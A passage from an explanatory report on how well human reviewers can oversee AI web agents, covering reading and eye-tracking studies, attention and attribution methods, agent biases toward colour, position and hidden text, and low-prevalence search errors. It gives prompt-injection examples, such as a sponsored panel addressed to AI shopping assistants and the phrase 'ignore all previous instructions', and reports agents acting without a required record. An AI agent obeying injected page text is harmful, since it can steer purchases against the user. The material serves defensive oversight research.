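The spell checkers spent nearly as long on the text as the thorough readers but understood about as little as the skimmers. Strukelj and Niehorster infer from the spell checkers' shorter saccades that they skipped fewer words, but the study did not count skipped words directly. If the inference is right, people can look at more of the words on a page and still understand less of it.

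Thorough readers took longer and went back up the page more often, most often to the early part of the text. The researchers suggest that this rereading helps people fill gaps in their understanding.

This matters for anyone who has to "check" a page for an agent, because "check" doesn't specify what to look for. A reviewer could spend a long time looking for strange wording or suspicious commands and still not work out that returning a lamp costs 20% of its price. The effect may be weaker for reviewers than for people checking spelling, who can do their task without following the meaning, because a malicious instruction is harder to recognise that way. The texts also contained no spelling errors, so the experiment can't show whether the slow, word-by-word reading would have found any.

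In a test closer to a reviewer's work, Soltan and colleagues gave 20 medical students single sentences about clinical topics, some of which were false. One false sentence stated that type 2 diabetes can cause "panda eyes", or bruising around the eyes. On the first pass, the students spent about the same time on true and false sentences. When reading carefully, they then spent 2.1 seconds rereading a false sentence and 1.7 seconds rereading a true one. When skimming, they reread both kinds for about half a second, and the small difference was not statistically reliable.

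This suggests that careful readers checked the sentences against what they already knew and reread them when something didn't fit, and that skimmers did this much less. But the researchers had not asked anyone to look for false statements, and some skimmers may have noticed an error and moved on without rereading it. An experiment with only 20 people could also easily miss a small effect.

In a separate test with 28 students, naming the diagnosis before a list of symptoms reduced the time both groups spent reading and rereading the list. Soltan and colleagues think seeing the diagnosis first brought relevant knowledge to mind. The test measured reading time, so it doesn't show that such a cue would help anyone catch a mistake.

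### Links and emphasis

The design of a page also affects what people read. In *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks*, Fitzsimmons, Jayes and colleagues (2020) placed chosen words in edited Wikipedia articles and showed each one as either a blue link or plain black text. Thirty-two people from a university, aged 18 to 31, read 20 articles for comprehension and then skimmed another 20.

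When reading for comprehension, readers skipped about half of the chosen words, whether or not the words were links. When skimming, they still skipped 48–52% of the linked words, but they skipped 63–68% of the unlinked ones. They also seemed to process unlinked words less fully when they did look at them, because a word's rarity barely affected how long they looked. Skimmers looked at rare unlinked words for 205 milliseconds and common ones for 204, compared with 221 and 201 for linked words.

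The links in that experiment did nothing when clicked. In a second experiment, another 32 people could click links to move between articles, and the difference in skipping did not recur. The skipping rates from the two experiments are hard to compare, because the second counted a word only if the person had looked at the sentence containing it. But the sign of shallow processing for unlinked words appeared again, this time even when people were supposed to be reading for comprehension.

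Those readers answered 66% of the true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 91% in the first experiment and about 50% expected from guessing. Choosing where to go next may have taken attention away from the text. Fitzsimmons and colleagues also note that the second experiment asked questions less often, so people may have taken them less seriously. A reviewer who clicks through an agent's sources similarly has to both navigate and read.

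Links also affect which text seems important. In *The impact of hyperlinks, skim reading and perceived importance*, Jayes, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2022) had people rate the importance of sentences from Wikipedia articles. Sentences with links got higher ratings than those without. A different group then read the articles while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements. These readers spent longer on highly rated sentences, but the difference was smaller when they skimmed.

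Skimmers may still favour important passages, but less strongly than careful readers do, which would make this result compatible with the 2011 finding that skimmers direct their attention to important text. Jayes and colleagues also cite earlier work in which asterisks made minor information seem more important than it was. A page's designer can therefore influence which parts a skimmer treats as important. On the lamp page, the shop emphasises "Buy now" and puts its protection plan in small grey type.

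### The F-shaped pattern

The best-known claim about reading on the web is that people scan a page in an F shape. They read across the top, read across again a little lower, and then look down the left side. The right-hand ends of the lower lines get the least attention. The claim comes from a Nielsen study of 232 users, according to The Next Web (2015).

Whether people read in an F-shape depends on the page and the reader, though designers have often treated the pattern as a general rule. Pernice (2017), in *F-Shaped Pattern of Reading on the Web*, says it occurs when the text has little or no formatting, the reader wants to get through it efficiently, and the reader isn't interested enough to read every word. A long page of returns terms could easily meet all three conditions.

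People scan differently in other conditions. Smashing Magazine's *F-Shape Pattern And How Users Read* (2024) describes a "spotted" pattern, in which people skip large blocks of text and look for particular words, links or dates. A shopper looking for the lamp's price might do this. In the "commitment" pattern, highly motivated people read everything. Reviewers might be motivated enough to do this, but Pernice advises designers not to expect it often.

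Duggan and Payne did not find an F-shape among their skimmers, and they wrote in 2009 that the pattern still needed a controlled study. Their students had to learn from an entire article, whereas web users often just want to know whether a page is worth reading. Weinreich and colleagues found a pattern resembling the F-shape in their record of clicks. Outside Google's results pages, about 45% of clicks on links fell in an area slightly larger than the top-left quarter of the first screen. Websites put many of their links there, so this is only weak evidence about where people read.

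### Areas that look like advertising

People also tend to ignore parts of a page that look like adverts, a habit known as banner blindness. Jan Benway and David Lane described it in 1998. They asked people to find specific information on a website, and the participants often missed links to it inside large, colourful banners. The banners were meant to stand out most on the page, so making a warning bigger and brighter could backfire if it starts to look like an advert.

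The finding is old, and many adverts now imitate the articles or search results around them. People may read these more often because they don't recognise them as adverts. But the rival lamp on the invented page is in a separate panel with a "Sponsored" badge, the kind of area people have learned to ignore. If that panel contained a sentence addressed to AI shopping assistants, the shopper might never look at it, while an agent working from the page's text would receive it along with the price and the returns terms.

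## What does a model do with the text that a reader skips?

Whether the text a reader skips matters depends on what the model does with it. An agent may receive every word of the "Sponsored" panel and still pick the lamp it would have picked without the panel.

### Tokens and attention

A language model converts each token, typically a short word or part of a longer one, into a list of numbers. It revises those numbers through a series of layers and then uses them to predict the next token. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, in which a calculation called attention lets each token's numbers take in information from other tokens:

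softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

For every token, the model calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what information would be useful at that point in the text, the key represents the kind of information the token offers, and the value is the information itself. Q, K and V hold these lists for all the tokens, and d is the length of each key.

This example uses invented numbers and three tokens: "lamp", "costs" and "38". In models that write text, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the example follows "38", which can draw on all three. The query for "38" is (1, 1, 1, 1), so d is 4.

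| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| costs | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| 38 | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

The third column multiplies the matching entries of the query and the key and adds up the results. For "costs", that is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the lists are long. Softmax then raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. For "lamp", that is 7.39 ÷ 11.11 = 0.67. Finally, the model multiplies each value by its weight and adds them together:

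0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (5, 5) ≈ (7.9, 2.1)

Most of the result comes from "lamp", so later layers can treat 38 as the price of a lamp. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the model can't skip a word completely, as a reader's eyes can. But it can give a word so little weight that the word makes no practical difference.

A model repeats this calculation many times. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sood, Tannert and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of XLNet, a 2019 language model, that has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. Every head calculates its own weights, so there are 384 weights between the same two tokens, and no single number measures how much attention the model gives to the restocking fee.

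### Measuring influence

The restocking fee could be in an agent's input, receive a large attention weight from several heads, and still have no effect on which lamp the agent buys. To find out whether it has an effect, researchers remove it and run the model again. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, count text as influential if removing it would substantially change what the model generates. *AttriBoT* (2024) applies the same idea to one sentence, paragraph or document at a time, under the name leave-one-out:

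influence = log P(answer | whole page) − log P(answer | page without the passage)

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of recommending the £65 lamp given the whole page, and a 10% chance given the page without the hidden sentence. The sentence's influence on that recommendation is log 0.3 − log 0.1, or about 1.1, because it triples the probability. If the chance had stayed at 30%, the influence would be zero, whatever the attention weights were.

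The score applies to only one answer. The restocking fee may not affect which lamp the agent picks but may strongly affect its summary of the returns terms. Repetition also distorts the score. If the page gives the price twice, deleting either copy changes the answer little, although deleting both would change it more.

Another complication is that the model may already know what the passage says. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) accounts for this by calculating each passage's share of the total positive influence. If a passage has less than an equal share, the method attributes that part of the answer mainly to the model's prior knowledge. This rule is rough because one decisive sentence can push several mildly useful ones below the cut-off.

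The main practical problem with leave-one-out is the number of runs it needs. It takes one run for the whole page and another for each passage, as *Jevidence* (2026) points out, so a page with 200 sentences needs 201 runs to explain one decision.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three agents, built on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models, by making one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 cases and leaving the task and tools unchanged. Removing the record made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted without the record, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied it, though it may not have noticed before acting that the record was missing.

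In 22 of the cases, the researchers also changed the record so that it ruled the action out. This reduced the rate of action by 55 to 70 points, more than removing the record did. So a reviewer who sees in the log that an agent looked up the right record can't assume that its decision depended on the record's contents.

### The dispute over attention weights

The model calculates attention weights anyway, so using them seems to make the extra runs unnecessary. Many researchers have used them as explanations, often by shading the words with the highest weights.

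Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this in their 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights matched poorly with other measures of importance, and that they could often change the weights a lot without changing the output much. If two very different sets of weights lead to the same answer, it is hard to say that either set explains it. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that attention weights helped predict the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, predicted it better.

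Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether attention weights can predict the effect of removing text. One of their examples pairs a report of an American football game with a question about a player's shortest field goal. One attention head gave high weights to the three distances the player had kicked, while two others gave high weights to apparently unrelated words. When the researchers averaged all the heads, a seemingly arbitrary token scored highest.

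AT2 learns how much to rely on each head by removing random parts of the text from 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and fitting these weights to the changes in output. It can then score a new example in less than half the time the model takes for a single run. It did about as well as methods that need many removals for every example. Plain averaging across heads did poorly on one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. *ContextCite* (2024) had found that averaging worked for some models but not others.

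This settles part of the dispute. Averaged attention weights are an unreliable explanation, but some heads carry information about influence, and researchers can identify them by checking against removals. Removal is therefore still the standard, and attention is at best a fast way to estimate what removal would show. The test also used only small models, with up to eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

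An attention map would also predictably mislead a reviewer. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes "attention sinks", tokens at the very start of the input that receive a lot of attention weight even when they are unimportant. For some models, a complete map isn't available. According to *Jevidence*, some layers in Qwen models use a form of attention that has no such weights.

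### Model attention and human gaze

Other researchers have compared attention weights with eye tracking to see whether models and people focus on the same words. The two studies below are now of historical interest only, because their models are much less capable than current ones.

Sood and colleagues recorded 23 native English speakers reading film plots of 200 to 250 words. The comparison used the sessions in which people could see the plot while choosing among five answers to a question. The researchers calculated each word's share of the readers' gaze and of the model's attention, then measured the gap between the two with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares match exactly.

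They tested nine trained copies each of XLNet and two older designs, LSTMs and CNNs. For each of 32 plots, they checked whether more copies answered correctly when the gap was smaller.

| Model | Accuracy | Correlation between the gap and the number of correct copies |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84% | −0.73 |
| CNN | 83% | −0.72 |
| XLNet | 91% | −0.16 (not significant) |

The LSTMs and CNNs did better on plots where their attention was closer to human gaze. XLNet was the most accurate model, yet its attention was less like human gaze than the LSTM's, which is good evidence that a model doesn't need to distribute its attention as people do to answer well. XLNet also showed no correlation between accuracy and similarity to human gaze, but this is weaker evidence. It answered nearly every question correctly, so its scores hardly varied and a strong correlation was unlikely to appear.

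*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared the time people spent on each word with the attention of three transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and T5. It used recordings of 12 people reading single sentences for two tasks. In one, they judged whether 400 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. In the other, they looked for a particular kind of relationship in 407 sentences from Wikipedia.

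The correlation between attention and gaze depended heavily on how attention was measured. Averaging the weights in the last layer gave little or no correlation. "Attention flow", which treats the layers as a network of pipes and calculates how much can pass through them from each word, gave correlations of about 0.6 for the film reviews and 0.4 to 0.6 for Wikipedia.

Those correlations look high, but the readers had also seen 48 of the Wikipedia sentences without any task, and the results for these show that much simpler methods come close:

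| Compared with human gaze | Ordinary reading | Reading for the task |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, averaged attention | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| E-Z Reader, a psychological model of eye movements | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Rarity of each word | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Word frequencies correlate with gaze at about 0.5 to 0.6, even though they contain no information about what a sentence means. Much of BERT's match with gaze probably also comes from word frequency, since people and models both give little attention to common words like "the". The match was much weaker for content words. In the film reviews, the correlation for attention flow was 0.16 for nouns and verbs and 0.12 for proper nouns. Proper nouns include the names of products, sellers and websites, which someone overseeing an agent often needs to check.

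Brandl and colleagues also fed words to a BERT model trained on the Wikipedia task, starting with the most important as ranked by either human gaze or attention flow. The human gaze ranking led to the right answer more effectively. So a measure can resemble human gaze fairly well and still be a mediocre guide to what influences the model.

*Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025) reviews work that includes GPT models and finds that how closely model attention matches human gaze varies with the layer, the way attention is measured, and the task. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) extends the comparison to people reading chatbots' answers. This research does not test agents working through web pages, and it differs from asking a model to predict where people will look.

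### Colour, size and position

Researchers can study web agents without using attention weights, by changing the page and counting what the agent clicks. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* with saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR. On each page, they took the first item in the list and made 48 variants that changed only its appearance or position. Four agents browsed the pages through screenshots, scrolling and clicking as a person would, with 50 trials for each variant.

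| Agent | Clicks on the original item | Highest variant | Lowest variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Computer Use Agent | 36% | Orange background, 50% | In the sidebar, 6% |
| UI-TARS 7B | 26% | Larger text, 41% | In the sidebar, 6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 32% | Item enlarged by half, 68% | Slightly blurred picture, 6% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 28% | Green background, 77% | Last in the list, 3% |

Coloured backgrounds raised the click rate by 11.7 percentage points on average, and larger items also got more clicks. Moving the item down the list reduced clicks for nearly every agent on nearly every site. Fonts and text colours had little effect overall.

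The effects behind these averages varied greatly between agents. The five most effective variants for UI-TARS were all changes to the font or its size. One shade of purple cut GLM's click rate from 28% to 6%, although other colours more than doubled it. Blurring only the picture rarely had much effect on most agents, but blurring the whole item, including its text, usually reduced clicks a lot. Yu and colleagues infer that the agents relied mainly on the text even though they received it as an image. Qwen's result in the table is an exception.

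Yu and colleagues argue that agents share people's sensitivity to colour, size and position. Their evidence about people comes from earlier research, since nobody measured how people responded to the same 48 variants. The item also started at the top of the page, so moving it could hardly improve its position. Three of the four agents used small open models, and a larger model might compare the lamps' prices more carefully and be less influenced by a bright background.

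### What agents can use in an advertisement

In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) tested agents on a copy of an Austrian news site with adverts added. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash worked mainly from the page's structure, while OpenAI's Operator, an earlier browsing agent, worked from screenshots. All four are old now, but the experiment shows how the way an agent reads a page determines which adverts it can detect.

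The researchers made several versions of a banner at the side of the page that advertised subscriptions, and ran each version ten times per agent:

| Version of the banner | Claude | GPT-4o | Gemini | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Order Now" button drawn in the picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real button placed over the picture | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Description in text positioned off the screen | 9 | 10 | 10 | Not tested |

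All three versions would look much the same to a person. For the agents that used the page's structure, only the second and third banners had anything to mark them as buttons. Off-screen text, like the help line on the lamp page, raised these agents' clicks from zero to nearly ten out of ten. Operator could presumably see the drawn button, but it always used the "Subscribe" link at the top of the page.

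The agents had more trouble with video. One video showed a discount code for two of its 12 seconds, and the agents caught it in only one run, because GPT-4o happened to stay on the page long enough. When the researchers added the same information as hidden text, the agents used the text and ignored the video.

The agents also stopped early. Nitu and colleagues asked the agents to find a discount code on the tenth page of a feed that kept loading as they scrolled, and none found it. GPT-4o and Gemini scrolled less than once per run on average, and Claude scrolled 2.5 times. The researchers call this satisficing, the term Duggan and Payne used for skimmers who leave a paragraph early. The behaviour looks similar, but the agents were settling for an answer or giving up, and the study doesn't show why.

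People and agents can both overlook a banner, but for different reasons. People skip it because it looks like an advert. An agent that reads the page's structure misses it if the code doesn't mark anything as clickable, which a seller can fix without changing what the shopper sees.

### Position in long inputs

Scrolling affects which text enters the agent's input. Position can also matter after the text is there.

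The best-known finding is called "lost in the middle". *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) recounts that Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models from 2023 a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. The models did best when that document came first or last and worse when it was in the middle. Similarly, people recalling a list usually remember the first and last items best.

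Later studies sometimes failed to find the effect. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, offer an explanation based on the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. They tested six open models and found that the models did worst with text in the middle when the input filled no more than half the window. In longer inputs, the advantage for text near the start faded, and models did best with text near the end.

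They also paired each reasoning question with a simpler one about a fact it depended on. Models answered the reasoning question correctly 72–82% of the time when they got the simpler one right, but only 35–52% of the time, about chance, when they got it wrong. Most of the effect of position on reasoning therefore seems to come from failing to find the fact.

Strong recent models mostly no longer have this problem with single facts. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the document with the answer at five positions among 20. In English, the gap between GPT-5.2's best and worst positions was 2.1 percentage points, which could be chance with 500 questions at each position. The gap for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B was 6.8 points. DeepSeek-V4's gap was small in English but 6.2 points in Arabic.

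In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash made no errors finding single facts in inputs of up to a million characters, and GPT-5 scored 94% at that length. Models did worse when they had to find and combine several facts. The smaller, cheaper models that developers may use in agents can be less reliable. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% for facts halfway through the input, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered about half of the inference questions correctly when the relevant facts were in the middle.

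Training can remove much of the effect. *LongCrafter* (2026) trained two small models on different sets of examples, then tested them with the relevant document in 20 different positions. After training on one set, the models found the document nearly every time in any position, but with other sets, accuracy fell to as low as 40% at later positions.

The largest recent drops come from a different kind of test. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem either at the end of the input or in the middle of other maths problems. The table shows how many percentage points newer models lost or gained when the problem moved to the middle.

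| Model | Other problems had solutions (64,000 tokens) | Other problems had no solutions (8,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −56 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −32 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −20 |

With only 50 problems per condition, the small differences mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. Even those don't show that the models failed to take in the target problem, because the models seem to have often solved a different one. In an earlier round with five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem. When Zhang and colleagues added a second copy of the target at the end of an 8,000-token input, accuracy returned to within four points of normal. The test therefore mainly measures which text a model treats as its task, and it is weaker evidence about whether a model uses a fact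 buried in the middle of a page.

Tests that ask for a particular fact are also limited because they measure only what a model can do with a passage on request. A model that can find the restocking fee when someone asks about returns may not mention it when someone asks for a lamp under £40. A reviewer needs to know whether the passage affected the agent's decision, even when nobody asked the agent to explain that decision.

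### Where people and models part

People and agents that use screenshots seem to be drawn to many of the same things, such as large items, strong colours and the top of the page. This makes people a weaker check on those agents. If the lamp shop puts the £65 lamp first on an orange background, the design may lead the agent to choose it and may also make that choice look natural to the reviewer. Comparing the price with the original request would be safer than looking at the page again.

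People and models differ most in what they take in from long or undisplayed text. A strong model that receives the returns terms can usually find the fee in the ninth paragraph, which many people would never reach, and an agent that uses the page's structure can respond to off-screen text. Review matters most for passages that people skip but that change what the agent does. Eye tracking can identify the skipped passages, but finding out which of them influenced the agent requires removing them and running the agent again.

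## Why do people miss things they look at?

A shopper can look at the restocking fee without noticing that it matters. In the formula for catching a problem, this is a failure of the third factor, "recognised". Researchers have studied such failures for decades in professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Not all of the findings carry over to checking an agent's work, because those professionals mostly look for shapes, such as a tumour or a knife, while someone checking an agent's work looks for a meaning, such as a charge the user never agreed to.

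### How much one fixation takes in

After a collision, drivers sometimes insist that they looked at the spot where the motorcyclist was and saw nobody. Road-safety researchers call this "looked but failed to see". In *Normal blindness*, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) also apply the term to missed tumours and typos, and argue that all these errors come from how vision normally works.

One cause is that people can identify only a limited number of items each time their eyes pause. Suppose 17 letters are close enough to the point of fixation for a person to identify any one of them. At 20 letters a second, a plausible rate for this kind of search, the person could identify four or five letters in a fixation of 200 to 250 milliseconds. Even at 40 to 50 a second, the highest rate anyone proposes, they would identify only 8 to 12.

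People also miss things that take too long to identify. While a person attends to an object, evidence about what it is builds up, and they identify it when the evidence reaches a threshold. If that takes too long, they move on to another object. Wolfe and colleagues support this with an experiment in which people searched groups of photographs for specific objects, such as one particular shoe, and for categories, such as any fruit. Deciding that a lemon is a fruit takes longer than recognising a particular shoe. When the specific objects were much more common, people missed items from the categories at seven times the rate of the specific objects. The researchers see no reason why people would have attended to the lemons less often, so they conclude that people attended to many of them but moved on too soon.

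This is probably the most useful result for someone checking prose, because reviewers mostly look for categories. They can quickly check a specific target like "The price is £38", but to find "anything the user didn't ask for", they have to understand the line about the protection plan before they can tell that it belongs in that category. If they check for both at once, they may read at a pace that suits the price but is too fast for the category. The experiment used photographs, though, so the result might not hold for sentences.

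People also tend not to know what they have missed. According to Wolfe and colleagues, observers who have looked at one spot for a quarter of a second are likely to be convinced that they saw and understood whatever was there. A reviewer's sincere statement that they read the whole page is therefore weak evidence that they took it in.

### Things nobody expected to find

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else. In the best-known experiment, published by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in 1999, people counted basketball passes in a video. About half didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

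Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe ran a similar experiment on experts in 2013. They asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which are small round growths, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last case. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

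The radiologists were looking for small, white, round things, and the gorilla was large and dark. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that expertise guided their attention to likely nodules around the gorilla and away from the gorilla. Laboratory results fit this explanation. When people track black shapes and ignore white ones, they notice an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reverses when they track white shapes.

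Spotting a gorilla in a scan is a very different task from noticing a sentence on a web page. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) studied a more similar task in *Don't blink*, which tested doctors on written reports. They gave 90 physicians 12 minutes to read four typical radiology reports and describe any abnormalities. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. For 46 of the doctors, it was a normal eye examination ("The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light") in the middle of a description of the spine. For the other 44, it was a line from the TV series *Doctor Who* that warned the reader not to blink.

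Only 10 of the 46 doctors (22%) picked out the eye examination, while 33 of the 44 (75%) picked out the television quote. Experienced doctors did not do reliably better than trainees. Of the 43 who noticed either sentence, just one wrote that they would contact the radiology department about it, though the others may have seen little point in doing so for an exercise at a teaching conference.

The 22% probably understates how many doctors noticed the eye examination. The researchers asked for abnormalities, and a healthy pupil isn't one, so a doctor could have found the sentence odd and written nothing. The researchers also didn't track eye movements, so some doctors may have skipped the line. But there is a large gap between how often doctors reported the two sentences, and text is plausibly harder to notice when it matches the style of its surroundings. On the lamp page, "ignore all previous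 instructions" would stand out like the television quote, while a sentence recommending the £65 model would look like normal shop copy.

Other medical studies have similar weaknesses. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 articles and concluded that most don't clearly show inattentional blindness rather than some other kind of miss. They require that the object be entirely unexpected, that people can do their main task without detecting it, and that the researchers ask directly whether people saw it. One study showed people three images containing a gorilla, but anyone who spotted the first would have been looking for the others. The experiment by Kates and colleagues also doesn't meet these requirements, since the doctors' task was to report abnormalities and nobody asked them directly about the extra sentence.

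Hults and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of a miss makes no difference to the patient, but it affects which remedies could work. Tests of attention and memory predict who will do well when people know what might appear, but a meta-analysis of 38 articles that the review cites found that they hardly predict who will notice something unexpected. An organisation therefore probably can't solve this by hiring reviewers who score well on such tests. The evidence on experience is mixed. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard.

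Telling people what to look for seems to help much more. In another study in the review, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 of 60 patients who were known to have them. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. An overseer who knows about prompt injection and preselected charges is closer to the second group. But a warning can cover only problems somebody has thought of, and the ones it covers may still be very rare.

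### Rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in images loosely modelled on scans of luggage. They changed how often a tool was present:

| Images with a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

This rise in misses is called the low-prevalence effect. It has two main explanations, and both may be right. As targets become rarer, people may demand more evidence before they report one, or they may stop searching sooner.

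Signal detection theory separates the first explanation from a simple loss of ability. It uses the hit rate H, the share of targets that a person reports, and the false-positive rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The first measure, d′, is sensitivity, or how well the person can tell targets from harmless items. The second, c, is the threshold for reporting a target, and a higher value means the person needs more evidence. Here are two invented reviewers:

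| | Hit rate | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to common targets | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| Used to rare targets | 70% | 2% | 2.6 | 0.8 |

Two reviewers can be equally good at telling targets from other items, yet one can miss three times as many targets because they need stronger evidence before reporting one. When targets are rare, this higher threshold can reduce total errors. Among 1,000 items with 10 targets, the reviewer with the lower threshold would miss one target and raise 99 false alarms, for 100 errors in all. The other would miss three and raise about 20, for 23 errors. The higher threshold is a bad choice only if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, which is often true when a payment or a leaked password is involved.

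The evidence for a shift in the threshold is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, and sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and the team could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. The analysis is still a useful check because Jeremy Wolfe co-wrote much of the earlier research and this work comes from a separate team.

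Evidence that people stop searching early when targets are rare comes from how long they search and where they look. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) found that the time people took to answer "no target" changed with how common targets were, while the time they took to report a target did not. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that searchers fixate fewer objects when targets are rare. Misses from early stopping belong to the "looked at" factor in the formula, because the person never looks at the target. Early stopping may not matter in every kind of search. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes the higher miss rate for rare targets in changing displays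 to the amount of evidence people need before they report a target.

Some misses in the laboratory may happen more because people press the wrong button than because they fail to see the target. People who press "no" hundreds of times in a row can press it again before they stop themselves. When an experiment let people correct their previous answer, they caught many of these mistakes. An agent's user who clicks "approve" by reflex might also benefit from a chance to correct it, but only if the action is reversible.

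### Rare targets outside the laboratory

The best field test comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 cases, half of them with cancer, into a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists in the clinic missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so that cancer was no longer rare, they missed 12%. The session also differed from the clinic in other ways. For instance, a false alarm would not bring a real patient back for more tests.

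The effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found that people did not miss rare lesions more often than common ones, even when they had no medical training. The researchers suggest that their task may have been too easy, since people made few errors of any kind.

The differences are much larger for extremely rare targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may explain part of the gap. The result also suggests that people respond to how often each particular item appears. A reviewer who corrects an agent's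 small mistakes every day might still be poor at catching a type of problem they have never seen.

In an experiment with email, each participant handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1% than at the higher rates. Each person in the 1% condition saw only three attacks, too few to judge any individual's performance, but the overall pattern matches the one for luggage. It also means that a good filter, by removing most attacks, makes the remaining ones rarer and harder for people to catch.

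Instructions aimed at AI are far rarer than any of these targets. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight pages per million. Somebody who checked 100 random pages a day would take more than three years on average to reach the first one, and the instruction would probably be invisible. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed used rates between 2% and 5%, so applying their results to these instructions means extrapolating a long way. The experiments are a better guide to preselected charges and ordinary agent errors, which are more common.

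In the meta-analysis, people who were told after every trial whether they were right raised their threshold by about one standard deviation more than people who got no feedback. In some tasks without feedback, people even lower their threshold as targets become rare. When Levari and colleagues (2018) had people judge whether research proposals were unethical, they began to object to ambiguous proposals as clearly unethical ones became scarcer.

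That result matters here because judging whether something is ethical depends on its meaning, not on a visible shape such as the outline of a knife. A reviewer who sees an agent's proposed actions one at a time, and never learns whether approving them was right, might likewise become too suspicious instead of too lenient. But the participants only had to judge the proposal they were shown, whereas a reviewer often has to find the questionable sentence first. Reviewers may also assume an action was safe because nothing went wrong after they approved it, even if the harm has yet to appear. The email experiment is closer to a reviewer's job, and in it attacks were most likely to succeed when they were rarest.

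### Finding one problem and missing the next

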